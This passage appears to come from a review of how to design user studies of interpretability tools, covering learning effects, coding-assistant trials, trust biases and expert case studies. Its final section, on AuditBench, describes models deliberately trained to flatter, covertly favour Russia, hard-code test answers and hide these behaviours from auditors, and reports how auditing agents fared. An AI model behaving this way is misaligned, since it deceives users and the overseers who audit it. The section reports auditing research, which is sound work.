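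Alvarez-Melis and colleagues found that participants who spent longer on the tutorial tended to give more accurate and thoughtful answers, and that even the less experienced did well if they took their time. They conclude that developers should treat a good tutorial as part of the tool, even for experienced users. The difficulties they observed support that advice, but the link between time and accuracy is weaker evidence. They had only ten participants and ran no statistical tests. Participants also chose how long to spend, so the more careful ones may have taken longer over everything. Everyone received the tutorial, so its effect on the answers is unknown.

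The study also shows that analysts given the same tutorial do not necessarily receive the same training. One person may read every equation while another skips to the examples. Recording the time each analyst spends on the tutorial and their answers to the check questions would at least let researchers describe how much each analyst knew when the test began.

### Hours of practice with coding assistants

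None of the interpretability tool studies described so far followed people for dozens of hours. Trials of AI coding assistants come closer. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran with 16 experienced programmers. The programmers listed 246 real tasks on software projects they already worked on, and the researchers randomly decided for each task whether the programmer could use AI. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant.

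The programmers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI. They had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed AI had cut the time by 20%. Analysts who feel they have mastered an interpretability tool could be equally wrong about whether it helps them.

The programmers had much more practice working without AI than with Cursor. They had spent an average of five years on their projects, mostly without AI. Nearly all had used a language model before, but only 44% had used Cursor. The researchers gave them live training and checked that they could ask Cursor to edit files, accept its changes and undo them. Like the practice blocks in the image experiment, this check covered basic operation.

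Becker and colleagues looked for a learning effect in several ways. Programmers who had used Cursor before the study were slowed down about as much as those who had not. Leaving out as many as the first eight AI tasks each person did made little difference. The researchers grouped tasks by how many hours of Cursor experience the programmer had at the time, and found no clear improvement over the first 50 hours.

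The effect seemed to change beyond 50 hours of experience, though only one programmer had that much. That programmer worked about 25% faster with AI. The programmer Simon Willison argued that the trial mainly showed how steep the learning curve is, since people slow down while they fit a new tool into their habits. Nate Rush, one of the researchers, replied that some earlier studies had found a benefit among programmers with similar or less experience of the tools.

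The evidence for a gain after 50 hours then became weaker. A second programmer, who had misreported their experience, told the researchers they had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. AI had slowed this person down. With both programmers in the group, the estimated benefit fell from about 25% to about zero. Two people are far too few to show whether long practice helps, and performance could still improve steeply after several hundred hours.

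Even a clear difference between heavy and light users would have been hard to interpret. People who find a tool useful tend to keep using it, so heavy users may have benefited from the start. Becker and colleagues also raise the possibility that people who rely on AI get worse at working without it. Suppose an analyst scores 70 without a tool and 75 with it, and a year later scores 60 without it and 75 with it. The tool's measured value has risen from 5 to 15, but the analyst does no better with the tool than before. Researchers who study long practice should therefore report both scores as well as the difference.

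### When practised users will not give up the tool

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with newer AI tools. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) write in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that they consider its results unreliable, largely because more programmers were now refusing to take part if they had to do some of their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged others.

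The new experiment included ten programmers from the first trial and 47 new ones, who completed more than 800 tasks. According to METR (2026), AI reduced the returning programmers' time by 18% (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new programmers' time by 4% (15% less to 9% more).

The returning programmers' change from 19% slower to 18% faster may not be due to practice, because the AI models had improved in the meantime and only ten of the original 16 programmers came back. Practice might explain why the returning group gained more than the new one, but the difference of 14 percentage points is only about as large as its standard error.

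Selection also affected the tasks. In surveys, 30% to 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without. Others left tasks unfinished when they couldn't use AI, and one completed none of those tasks. METR thinks the estimates probably understate the benefit of AI, because the people and tasks that would have gained most from it were the most likely to be missing.

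Interpretability researchers could face the same problem once a tool becomes part of normal work. A study of newcomers can easily include a condition without the tool, but it measures them before they have had much practice. Regular users have had that practice, but the most enthusiastic may decline to take part, and those who take part may have forgotten how they worked before. Researchers could recruit people before they know the tool, train half of them over several weeks and test everyone on the same tasks at the end. Such a study would take far longer than a single session. With the invented learning curves, 20 tasks would take each analyst eight or nine hours.

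METR considered running shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, which might persuade more people to follow the rules. It also considered assigning each person to work either with or without AI throughout. This would stop people from choosing tasks to suit the tool, but it would reduce statistical power and make it harder to recruit people willing to work without AI. Another option was to give everyone the same task, which would prevent participants from holding back the work for which AI helps most.

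METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that trains an AI model. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of two Anthropic models, the older Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, so they worked 1.8 times as fast.

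Nobody in this pilot had to work without AI, which removes the main reason for refusing to take part. However, the pilot therefore compares only one AI model with another, and doesn't measure how either compares with working unaided. The result also comes from one task, so the 1.8 figure might be larger or smaller on others. An equivalent study of interpretability tools would give practised analysts either their usual tool or a new one and track their progress on the same model over a full day. The analysts would need a training period with the new tool, or their experience with the old one would bias the comparison in the old tool's favour.

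## What analysts already know about the target model

Someone who has watched a model for an afternoon can often guess what it will do next, even without an interpretability tool. This experience raises analysts' scores without the tool, which leaves less room for the tool to improve them. What analysts see of the model first may also affect how they interpret later evidence.

### Learning to predict a model by watching it

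*It Takes Two to Tango* (Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues, 2017) tested how well people learn to predict a model from its outputs alone. The model answered questions about photographs by choosing from a list of 1,000 answers, and many of its mistakes followed a pattern. For example, when asked the colour of a small object, it might name the main colour of the whole photograph. It also answered questions about things not in the photograph.

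Each online worker saw one question, such as "What room is this?", with 100 photographs. Some workers predicted whether the model would answer correctly, and others predicted its exact answer. After each prediction on the first 50 photographs, one group saw what the model had done and a comparison group did not. No one received feedback on the last 50, which served as the test.

| Prediction | Always choosing the most common outcome | Workers without feedback | Workers with feedback |
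|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the model will be right | 58% | 63% | 76% |
| The model's exact answer | 31% | 21% | 51% |

Both groups had made 50 predictions before the test, so practice at the task does not explain the difference. Workers with feedback also did much better than someone would by always giving the model's most common answer to that question, so they had learned more than which answer was most common.

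The researchers also showed some workers explanations. These were either bars showing the model's confidence in its top five answers, without the answers themselves, or one of two kinds of heatmap showing which parts of the image mattered. Workers who had both feedback and explanations did no better than workers with feedback alone, possibly because 50 examples had already taught them everything the explanations could. The follow-up paper, *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?* (Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues, 2018), therefore tested explanations on workers who had received no feedback. The explanations didn't significantly improve their performance either, so familiarity with the model was probably not the reason the explanations hadn't helped.

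The confidence bars may have contained too little information. A small neural network could predict the model's failures with 81% accuracy from the model's scores for all 1,000 answers, but with only 61% accuracy from the top five. The groups of workers were also small. In the 2017 experiment, each version of the task had only 14 workers, two for each of seven questions, so a gain of several points could have gone undetected.

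If a better explanation had let anyone predict 55% of the model's exact answers, it would have improved accuracy by 34 percentage points among workers without feedback and by 4 points among those with it. The exact-answer task took about 24 minutes for 100 photographs, so about 12 minutes of exposure would have removed most of the measured benefit. Researchers therefore need to report how much of the model's behaviour analysts had seen before the test. They also need to show the comparison group as many outputs as the group with the tool, since people who explore a model with a tool also learn from the model's outputs.

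How people see a model's answers also matters. In another version of the exact-answer task, workers trained on groups of 4 to 16 photographs that had all received the same answer. They guessed 69% of the answers correctly during training but 42% when tested on single photographs, while workers who had trained on single photographs scored 51% on the test. Chandrasekaran and colleagues suggest that looking for what a group had in common distracted people from the details of each image. Many interpretability tools display groups of similar examples, so their users could also learn patterns that are hard to apply to a new case.

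### Exposure to language models

More recent experiments also find that people learn from a few interactions. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants who learned the right answer after each question adjusted their reliance on a language model's advice to match its accuracy. The researchers expected people to adjust less without that feedback, because they usually ask a model about things they do not already know. An analyst can see what a model does by running it, but to learn how often it is right, they also need the right answers.

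*Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes people who had to decide when a machine translation was bad enough to request another. Their decisions improved with each additional question. They were probably learning both how to do the task and where the translation system failed, but the improvement alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

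The same difficulty affects tests of explanations. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions. Their accuracy was 61.4% in the first phase without the model's explanations and 63.4% in the second phase with them. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. Participants may have learned about GPT-4 during the first phase, which would have raised their accuracy in the second, so even the 2-point gain may overstate how much the explanations helped.

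People also draw broad conclusions from single answers. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) studied how seeing a model answer one question changes how people expect it to answer another. One participant explained a change of mind by writing, "The LLM had a problem with an easy question". An analyst who sees such a failure in the first five minutes may spend the rest of the session looking for signs that the model is incompetent.

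### First impressions

Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, tested whether a system's early mistakes have a lasting effect. They analysed data from 111 people who had reviewed 40 photographs of insects and spiders, each with a species label and a highlighted region that supposedly explained the label. Participants believed the labels and highlights came from an AI, but an entomologist had prepared them. Nineteen of the labels were correct. Half the participants saw all the correct labels first, and the others saw all the wrong ones first.

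About half the participants had studied entomology for at least a year. In this group, those who saw the wrong labels first trusted the system much less on average. Novices could rarely tell when a label was wrong, which may be why the order made no clear difference to their trust. They overestimated the system's accuracy in both orders.

The difference in average trust is weaker evidence of bias than it appears. Participants rated their trust after every five photographs, and the average covers all eight ratings. An unbiased participant who reported the share of correct labels so far would have averaged about 80% in one order and 17% in the other. The final accuracy estimates are more informative, because by then everyone had seen the same 40 photographs. People with entomology training still gave significantly higher estimates if they had seen the correct labels first. A final questionnaire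 about trust showed no clear effect of order (p = .055).

Early impressions can also change how well people do a task. Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance*, gave students software that searched 30 cooking videos for actions and objects. The students had to work out whether kitchen staff were following certain rules. Four of the rules involved things the software recognised well, such as carrots, and four involved things it often missed, such as pineapples. The 110 students in the analysis started with one set or the other.

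Students who saw the software's weaknesses before its strengths made fewer mistakes about the rules, apparently because they relied more on their own checks. But they underestimated how well the software recognised the things it was good at. Half the students also saw explanations of the search results, but these did not significantly reduce their mistakes. When students later predicted what the software would find in a set of video frames, they were right about 60% of the time with or without explanations, though those who had seen explanations were more confident. *On the Importance of User Backgrounds and Impressions*, by Nourani, Roy and colleagues, reports the same experiment, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

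In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2020), 153 participants checked a simulated face detector on three rounds of 30 photographs. Its accuracy rose from 70% to 90%, stayed at 80% or fell from 90% to 70%, with 18 errors in total in each condition. Participants noticed whether the detector had improved or got worse, but their trust at the end did not differ significantly between the three conditions. People who had to correct the errors trusted the detector less than people who only marked each result right or wrong.

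People's opinions of a model can drift even when its accuracy stays the same. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, kept a face detector at 80% accuracy, yet people's estimates of its accuracy fell between the first round and the third. In two further experiments, with software that sorted textbook passages by subject, estimates rose over time although accuracy was again constant. If analysts rate a target model after using each of two tools, researchers could mistake this drift for an effect of the second tool unless they balance the order of the tools.

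### Two larger experiments

*Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 713 people in total. Participants saw heavily blurred photographs, each with a box that supposedly showed where an image classifier had found a face. They had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. The classifier did not exist, so the researchers could decide exactly when the box would be wrong.

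The first experiment tested whether it mattered when errors came within a single session of 40 photographs. The boxes were right 60% of the time for all three groups, but accuracy rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed constant for the third. The groups placed the boxes about equally well, with an average overlap of 75% or 76% with the true position. Their average ratings of the classifier were also almost identical, between 3.06 and 3.13 on a seven-point scale.

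The order of errors had a clear effect only when the classifier drew a wrong box on one of the most difficult photographs. On average, the participant's final box overlapped the wrong box by 19% if most errors had come early, and by 24% in the other two groups. Someone who corrected every box perfectly would still have scored about 12.5%, because half the wrong boxes missed the face completely and the others covered a quarter of it. Early errors reduced participants' agreement with the classifier above that baseline by about 40%. Each participant saw only eight such photographs, so the effect on the whole session was slight.

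The second experiment tested whether an impression of the classifier lasts from one session to the next. In the first session, the classifier was 40%, 60% or 80% accurate, depending on the group. Participants then waited five seconds while it was supposedly being updated. In the second session, every group saw the same 40 photographs, with 60% of the classifier's boxes correct. The classifier's earlier accuracy did not significantly affect participants' agreement with it or their ratings of it. Participants in every group placed the boxes with 78% accuracy, and the groups differed only slightly in how much their accuracy varied between the classifier's right and wrong boxes.

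Pesenti and colleagues suggest that people may reset their expectations when they hear that a model has changed. This is reassuring for developers who ask users to correct successive versions of a model, but less so for comparisons of interpretability tools, because analysts know that the target model is the same in both sessions. The participants were also lay people who made quick decisions about faces, and none had to investigate why a real model behaved as it did.

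### Why the findings differ

| Experiment | What varied | Effect of order |
|---|---|---|
| Nourani and colleagues, insects | All errors first or all errors last | Changed final accuracy estimates among people with entomology training |
| Nourani and colleagues, cooking videos | Weaknesses or strengths first | Fewer mistakes when weaknesses came first |
| Honeycutt and colleagues, faces | Accuracy rose or fell by 20 points, or stayed constant | None detected on trust |
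| Pesenti and colleagues, one session | Accuracy rose or fell by 40 points, or stayed constant | Less agreement with wrong boxes on difficult images when errors came early |
| Pesenti and colleagues, two sessions | Accuracy of 40%, 60% or 80% before a supposed update | None detected on agreement or ratings |

The insect experiment had by far the most extreme orders, with about 20 right or wrong answers in a row. When accuracy changes from 70% to 90%, people see both successes and failures from the start, so they are less likely to form a strong first impression.

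The tasks also gave people different opportunities to rely on the system. Participants in the face experiments had to judge every photograph themselves. Honeycutt and colleagues used photographs in which the detector's errors were obvious, so people had little reason to rely on it. Pesenti and colleagues blurred their photographs to make the task harder, and found one clear order effect, on the most difficult images. In the cooking experiment, students could accept a search result or spend time watching the video, so their opinion of the software influenced how much evidence they looked at. An open-ended audit is more like the cooking task, because an analyst who trusts the model may stop checking too soon. This explanation is plausible but untested, because no single experiment varied all these things.

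A tool can also shape an analyst's first impression of the model. A feature browser that opens with the most alarming features will give a worse impression than one that opens with a random selection, and the analyst may carry that impression into a session with another tool. Nourani and colleagues suggest showing users both correct and incorrect outputs at the start. Researchers comparing tools could show every analyst the same set of correct and incorrect outputs before anyone opens a tool.

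### When the analyst knows the answer

Experience with the target model causes the most trouble when the task is to find a hidden behaviour. An analyst who has already found the behaviour can report it again with any tool, or with none, however long the break between sessions.

Suppose 60% of analysts who are new to a model find its hidden fault with tool A, and 30% find it with tool B. Researchers run a crossover study, in which each analyst uses one tool in the first session and the other in the second, on the same model. Suppose also that analysts who fail in the first session are as likely to find the fault with their second tool as analysts who are new to the model.

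| Order | Can report the fault after session 1 | Can report the fault after session 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A then B | 60% | 60% + 30% of the remaining 40% = 72% |
| B then A | 30% | 30% + 60% of the remaining 70% = 72% |

The second session ends in a tie whatever the two success rates are, because the chance of succeeding with at least one of the tools does not depend on which one is used first. Averaging the two sessions gives A a lead of 15 points, half its true lead of 30. If the researchers revealed the fault to everyone after the first session, the second would still end in a tie, at 100%.

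Analysts can also learn about the target model in less obvious ways. Someone who failed to find the fault may still know several places where it isn't, and an analyst who has finished the study may mention the answer to one who hasn't. Analysts who know that every model in the study has a planted fault will also keep searching after an ordinary auditor would have stopped. Including some models without a fault helps with this problem and lets researchers measure how often each tool leads to false alarms.

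### New analysts, matched models or fresh components

The safest remedy is to use each analyst only once per target model. Chandrasekaran and colleagues did not let workers do a second task because "their familiarity with Vicki", the target model, "would leak over". Their 2018 study therefore needed 280 people for 280 tasks, which made it slow even on a large online marketplace. Few teams could find that many interpretability specialists. AI agents can start each attempt with no memory of the last, which makes repeated tests such as those in AuditBench easier.

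Matched target models allow each analyst to use both tools, each on a different model. The models should be about equally difficult, but researchers cannot rely on that. Suppose tools A and B are equally good, and analysts find the fault 60% of the time in model 1 and 30% of the time in model 2. If everyone uses A on model 1 and B on model 2, A will appear to be 30 percentage points better. Recruiting more analysts would make the estimate more precise but would not correct this error, and neither would changing the order of the sessions.

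If half the analysts use A on model 1 and the other half use it on model 2, both tools average 45% and the false difference disappears. The two pairings need equal numbers, because with 15 analysts in one and 9 in the other, A would still appear to lead by 7.5 points. The analysis should also include the target model as a factor, for the same reason it should include the session.

A pilot study is a poor substitute for this balancing. With 12 pilot analysts per model and success rates near 45%, the standard error of the difference in difficulty is about 20 percentage points, so two models could seem well matched when one is much harder. Difficulty can also depend on the tool. A fault triggered by a single word might be easy to spot in a grid of words but hard to find in a feature browser, while a subtle bias in tone might be easier to find in the feature browser. Balancing two such models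 gives a fair average for those two, but a different pair might favour the other tool.

Some carryover remains even when the models are matched. In informal tests, Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that people's skill at predicting one question-answering model carried over to another. Similarly, an analyst who has found one planted fault may have learned what kind of fault the researchers tend to plant. Using less similar models reduces this transfer but makes them harder to match for difficulty.

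For narrower tasks, researchers can keep the same model and give each condition different components, as Borowski and colleagues did with feature maps. A network has enough components for an analyst to make many predictions without seeing any component twice. Components also vary in difficulty, so each one should appear equally often with each tool across the whole group of analysts. This approach does not work when analysts search the whole model for one hidden behaviour, because finding it in one condition reveals the answer in all the others.

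## Case studies with specialists and observation at work

Developers of tools for interpretability researchers often run case studies instead of controlled experiments. They invite a few specialists, give them a realistic problem, watch them work and interview them afterwards. Usually all the specialists use the new tool, so the study has no comparison with work done without it.

### Why the groups are small

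In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a tool for checking the labels that language models give to SAE features. They chose case studies with three experts over a controlled experiment because research on SAEs is young and the task needs a lot of specialist knowledge. A controlled experiment with three experts would also have shown very little, because their scores with and without the tool would have to differ by about 50 points on average to be statistically significant (assuming the standard deviation of 20 points and correlation of 0.5 used earlier).

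Realistic user studies also take time. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) point out in *Interpreting Interpretability* that a study should resemble real work but becomes too cumbersome if it lasts over an hour. They combined close observation of a few people with a larger survey.

Close observation can show where people get stuck, which evidence they ignore and, if it continues for weeks, how their use of a tool changes. Without a comparison group, it cannot measure how much the tool helps or show that a specialist succeeded because of experience, since a newcomer might have succeeded too.

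### How far specialists agree

Kim and colleagues' experts examined all 16,384 features of an SAE trained on the language model Gemma 2 9B. They judged some features by hand, and a classifier trained on those judgements sorted the rest. Each session lasted three hours, with a 30-minute tutorial and about two hours of work. The experts had between one and three years of experience in interpretability, and their final counts were:

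| Category | Expert with 1 year | Expert with 1.5 years | Expert with 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label describes the feature well | 7,319 | 8,403 | 7,567 |
| Feature responds to unrelated texts | 7,613 | 7,123 | 7,369 |
| Label misses a pattern in spelling or wording | 820 | 70 | 1,187 |
| Label misses a pattern in topic or tone | 590 | 731 | 243 |
| Two features split one concept arbitrarily | 42 | 57 | 18 |

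All three experts traced most failures to the SAE and far fewer to its labels, which would give a research team reason to retrain the SAE before rewriting the labels. Their counts differed most for missed patterns in spelling or wording, where the highest was 17 times the lowest. But each expert had put only three to six features in that category by hand and the classifier added the rest, so the gap is weak evidence of how differently the experts judged features.

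To check the labels, one researcher and the language model Claude Opus 4.8 each labelled 233 features that at least one expert had categorised by hand, and the researcher then decided the final answers. Kim and colleagues scored labels against these answers using macro-F1, which gives each category equal weight and equals 1 for perfect agreement. The experts' labels scored 0.60 to 0.65, and the classifier's scored 0.23 to 0.29. With both sets of labels combined, the expert with one year of experience scored 0.41 and the one with three years scored 0.37. Three experts are too few to show whether experience matters, and the reference answers partly reflect how one of the tool's developers understood the categories.

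A simple rule based on automatic scores, with no human judgement, reached 0.36. Comparing the experts' result with this baseline shows what they added to automation. Measuring the tool's value would require comparing experts using DECODE with experts using an alternative such as a spreadsheet, but no one did the task with an alternative.

Combining the three experts' sessions raised the score to 0.62, mainly because it replaced every classifier label in the test with a human one. The test contained only features that one of the experts had labelled by hand. Most of the other 16,151 features still depended on a classifier, so 0.62 probably overstates the quality of the full set.

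In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) used independent component analysis, an older statistical method that, like an SAE, finds directions in a model's activations that people can try to name. Expert annotators labelled 150 randomly chosen components from three language models and had high confidence in 127 of the labels. To check the labels, a second expert wrote prompts that should activate each of those components and similar prompts that should not, ran them through the model and scored each label from 0 to 10.

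The second expert found 121 labels supported and six partly supported, and rejected none. Of the 127 labels, 112 scored at least 8. However, a high score could accompany a substantial revision:

| First label | Score | Second expert's label |
|---|---|---|
| After | 10 | The word "after" |
| Gaming language | 9 | Video-game discourse |
| Scientific research, citation | 9 | The full stop after a title in a scientific reference |
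| Water, removed | 8 | The word "water" |

The first two revisions change little, but the third would greatly change what an analyst predicts, because most of a scientific paper's text lies outside its reference list. In Liu and Han's tests, the component responded strongly to a reference for a well-known paper and hardly at all to an ordinary sentence about the same paper. The fourth revision drops half the original label. Two specialists can therefore agree that a label is broadly right and still expect different behaviour from the model.

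The review probably overstates how often two specialists would independently reach the same interpretation. The second expert saw the first label before testing it, and reviewed only labels that the first annotators felt sure about. The experts in Kim and colleagues' study worked separately, and their agreement was moderate to substantial (Cohen's kappa between 0.48 and 0.66, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement). The two tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, partly because DECODE is designed to direct people to ambiguous features.

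Reading a machine-written explanation before the evidence can mislead an analyst, as happened to one expert in Kim and colleagues' study. This expert, who had three years of experience, usually read the explanations before the example texts. For one feature, the expert read the explanation "missing", found few matches in the examples and marked the explanation as inadequate. The expert reversed the decision after a closer look turned up phrases such as "citation omitted", which fitted the explanation. The same thing happened with two other features. The two less experienced experts looked at the examples first and had no such reversals. Kim and colleagues recommend that tools show the evidence before the explanations, which they could not have concluded from a final accuracy score alone.

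### What remarks and ratings add

The expert with one year of experience, who had never used a tool for exploring features, said that DECODE's interface "felt dense at first" but caused no difficulty once its three stages became familiar. This suggests that someone who already knows about SAEs can learn the controls within one session. Kim and colleagues did not test less experienced users, so the study does not show how well a newcomer to SAEs would cope.

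This expert became comfortable with the interface but took longer per label, averaging 28 seconds in the first stage and 65 in the third. The other two experts also slowed down. Each stage required a different judgement, and all three experts found the last one hardest, so the timings cannot separate any speed gained through practice from the effect of harder judgements. The interviews were more useful for improving the tool. All three experts disliked having to choose their own confidence thresholds for the classifier, and one wanted to type in new text to see whether a feature responded.

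The *ConceptViz* study collected ratings from a larger group of 12 students, who all knew something about SAEs. After 20 minutes of training, they spent 20 minutes looking for the feature most relevant to "negative emotions" and another 20 exploring a concept of their choice. They then rated ten statements about the system on a five-point scale and answered interview questions.

Average ratings ranged from 4.33 for ease of learning to 4.67 for the overall workflow and for willingness to use the system again. Summed across the 12 participants, that is a difference of four points. Because the ratings were all high and so close together, it is hard to tell the system's stronger parts from its weaker ones. The researchers also did not report separate ratings for the three students with experience of explainability research, so we cannot tell from the averages whether experience affected how useful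 people found the system.

The first task could have produced a score, such as the share of students who found a suitable feature, but the published results consist of ratings and comments. The study also had no comparison tool, so a student who enjoyed ConceptViz might have found the same feature just as quickly in an ordinary feature browser.

The comments show more clearly where background knowledge mattered. One student said that choosing an SAE with the system required knowing that earlier layers tend to detect concrete patterns and later layers abstract ones. Another found that they sometimes had to change a feature's strength several times before learning anything useful. The researchers acknowledge that complete novices might face other problems, and that guided tasks may not be as complex as real research.

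### Trust in popular tools

Kaur and colleagues studied people who build machine-learning models for a living. They interviewed six data scientists at a large technology company about common problems in their work, then planted examples of these problems in a dataset about people's incomes. For instance, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the dataset's average age, as can happen when someone fills in missing values carelessly. A model trained on these data predicted unusually high incomes at exactly 38.

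Eleven other employees explored the data and the model in a programming notebook, each with one of two widely used tools. Six had a generalized additive model (GAM), which displays a separate curve for each input. Five had SHAP, which divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs. On average, participants noticed only 2.5 of the six problems, although they rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Four noticed the problem with age. One participant who saw the spike at 38 wrote that they were "not sure why" it was there, but that the explanation made sense.

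The researchers concluded that most participants trusted the tools too much. Some took popularity as a sign of quality, including one who said that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". A tool's reputation can therefore make people trust it before they have learned to use it. Another participant trusted the charts more because they were unlike anything the participant had seen. Participants rated their familiarity with the tools before the study at only 4 out of 7 on average, so these results do not show that long practice leads to over-trust.

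Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. Each saw charts from one of the two tools, and about half saw manipulated charts that showed the least important inputs as the most important. People who saw the manipulated charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, but both groups rated it about equally ready for use. Everyone had access to a tutorial, yet for any type of chart, no more than 6% could accurately say what the scores meant. About half did not understand the scores at all.

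People with more machine-learning experience read the charts more accurately and were more cautious about deploying the model. They also had less confidence in the model, but the correlation was only −0.27, so experience accounted for about 7% of the variation in confidence. The researchers had not planned these analyses, and more experienced people may have differed in other ways. There were also exceptions, such as someone with two months of experience who was worried by the spike in income around age 38, and someone with four years who saw no warning signs in manipulated charts.

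The survey included a controlled comparison of the tools, which the researchers assigned at random. People read the GAM charts more accurately than the SHAP charts and found them less demanding. But nobody in either study worked without a tool, so the low number of problems found does not show that the tools were useless or harmful. The 11 employees might have found even fewer problems with ordinary plots of the data.

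### Weeks and months of use

Kaur and colleagues caution that a longer study might have revealed different behaviour. People at work can return to a chart the next day or ask a colleague about it. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020) interviewed 22 practitioners at 20 companies for *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* and found that interpreting a model often involved several people: those who built it, those who looked for faults in it and those who used its results. A tool might be valuable because it helps an engineer explain a model to a doctor, which a test of analysts working alone would miss. Hong and colleagues considered observing workplaces but chose interviews to cover more industries, although people in interviews describe only what they remember and choose to report.

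In *eDIF*, Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues (2025) followed 16 interpretability researchers, selected from 29 applicants, for about six weeks. The team gave them remote access to a server in Germany, where they could experiment on language models too large for many researchers' own computers. Activation patching and the logit lens were among the techniques the participants used most.

Requests to the server rose from a few in mid-May to more than 700 on one day in late June. Heithoff and colleagues interpret this as a sign of growing familiarity, but the peak came in the final week of the project, when participants may have been hurrying to finish. Some had been away on holiday or busy with other work earlier. The researchers had also improved the system after collecting feedback halfway through. The number of requests does not show how much each of these factors contributed, or whether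 the experiments were any good.

About half of those who gave feedback estimated that the server saved them 10% to 30% of their time, a third said 30% to 50%, and one person said more. These proportions would fit a total of just six replies, and Heithoff and colleagues acknowledge that few people responded. Satisfied users may have been more likely to answer. People can also misjudge their own speed, as the programmers in METR's first trial did. The practical complaints are more reliable. Some downloads took up to 30 minutes, and experiments sometimes stopped partway. A short demonstration could miss these problems.

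*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) covers a much longer period. Its researchers followed one team for 18 months, from a trained image-recognition model to a working clinical system that its intended users had tested. They could trace how the need for particular explanations arose and how it shaped the team's design decisions. Because they studied only one team, they could not tell how the system would have turned out without those explanations.

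Short studies also do not measure how much people forget over time. Lincroft and colleagues tested people immediately after they used PatchLens, so the results do not show how much they remembered later. They note that learners then return to an ordinary chat window, which shows none of the internal workings they have just studied. An analyst who uses an interpretability tool every week would get regular reminders, while someone who audits one model a year might have to relearn much of the material.

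*Facilitating Longitudinal Interaction Studies of AI Systems* (2025) gives several reasons why long studies are rare. Researchers have to recruit people, keep them involved, choose suitable measures and keep fixing faults in the software, and they cannot watch every session. Recording the date of each software change would at least let them check whether people's work improved gradually, as expected from practice, or suddenly after an update.

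## AI agents as analysts

An AI agent (a language model that chooses its own next steps and calls tools) can start every run with no memory of the last one, whereas a person who has found a hidden behaviour will remember it. Researchers can therefore test every tool with the same agent on the same target without earlier runs affecting later ones.

In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues used AI agents to compare 13 tool configurations on 56 target models, with 16 runs for each pairing, or 11,648 runs in total. The 56 models share 14 hidden behaviours, each in four versions, and a person who had found a behaviour once would recognise it in the other three. Each person could therefore audit at most 14 models, so the same comparison would need at least 832 human specialists.

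An agent that starts without memories may still know about a public benchmark's hidden behaviours if its model was trained after the benchmark's release. The researchers also remember what worked. Sheshadri and colleagues, for example, tuned their tools on 12 of the 56 models before the main comparison.

### Results on AuditBench

The target models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B that play a fictional assistant. One always flatters the user, another quietly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another cheats on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the test answers. The researchers instilled each behaviour with either example conversations or invented documents describing it. They then trained the models not to confess by having them imitate evasive answers and, in some cases, also penalising confessions.

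The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the target, and most configurations also gave it one tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted up to ten descriptions of the hidden behaviour. A run succeeded if another language model judged at least one description correct. A reader commenting on Sheshadri and colleagues' announcement pointed out that allowing ten guesses sets a low bar for success.

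| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (the default agent) | 35.5% |
| Text completion, prefilling or user sampling | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Conversations collected by Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |

Text completion makes the target continue plain text outside the chat format. Prefilling fixes the first words of its reply, and user sampling makes it write the user's next message. In the scaffolded versions, a helper model writes 20 or 100 varied prompts, and the agent receives all the responses at once.

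The difference between two of these rates has a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points from chance variation between runs. The unscaffolded tools therefore made no detectable difference, while the scaffolded tools' lead is far too large to be due to chance. However, that lead depends heavily on the target models. Scaffolded text completion succeeded in 87% and 83% of runs on the two sets of models trained on documents, but in only about 31% on those trained on conversations.

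White-box tools, which read or change the target's activations, did best on models that were trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession, averaging 46.9% compared with 40.2% for the default agent. On the equivalent models trained on conversations, they scored within a point of the default. On models given the stronger training, they scored 3.5 to 3.8 points below it. Honesty steering, which pushes activations in a direction associated with honest answers, lowers these averages considerably. The other four white-box tools average about 3 points above the default overall.

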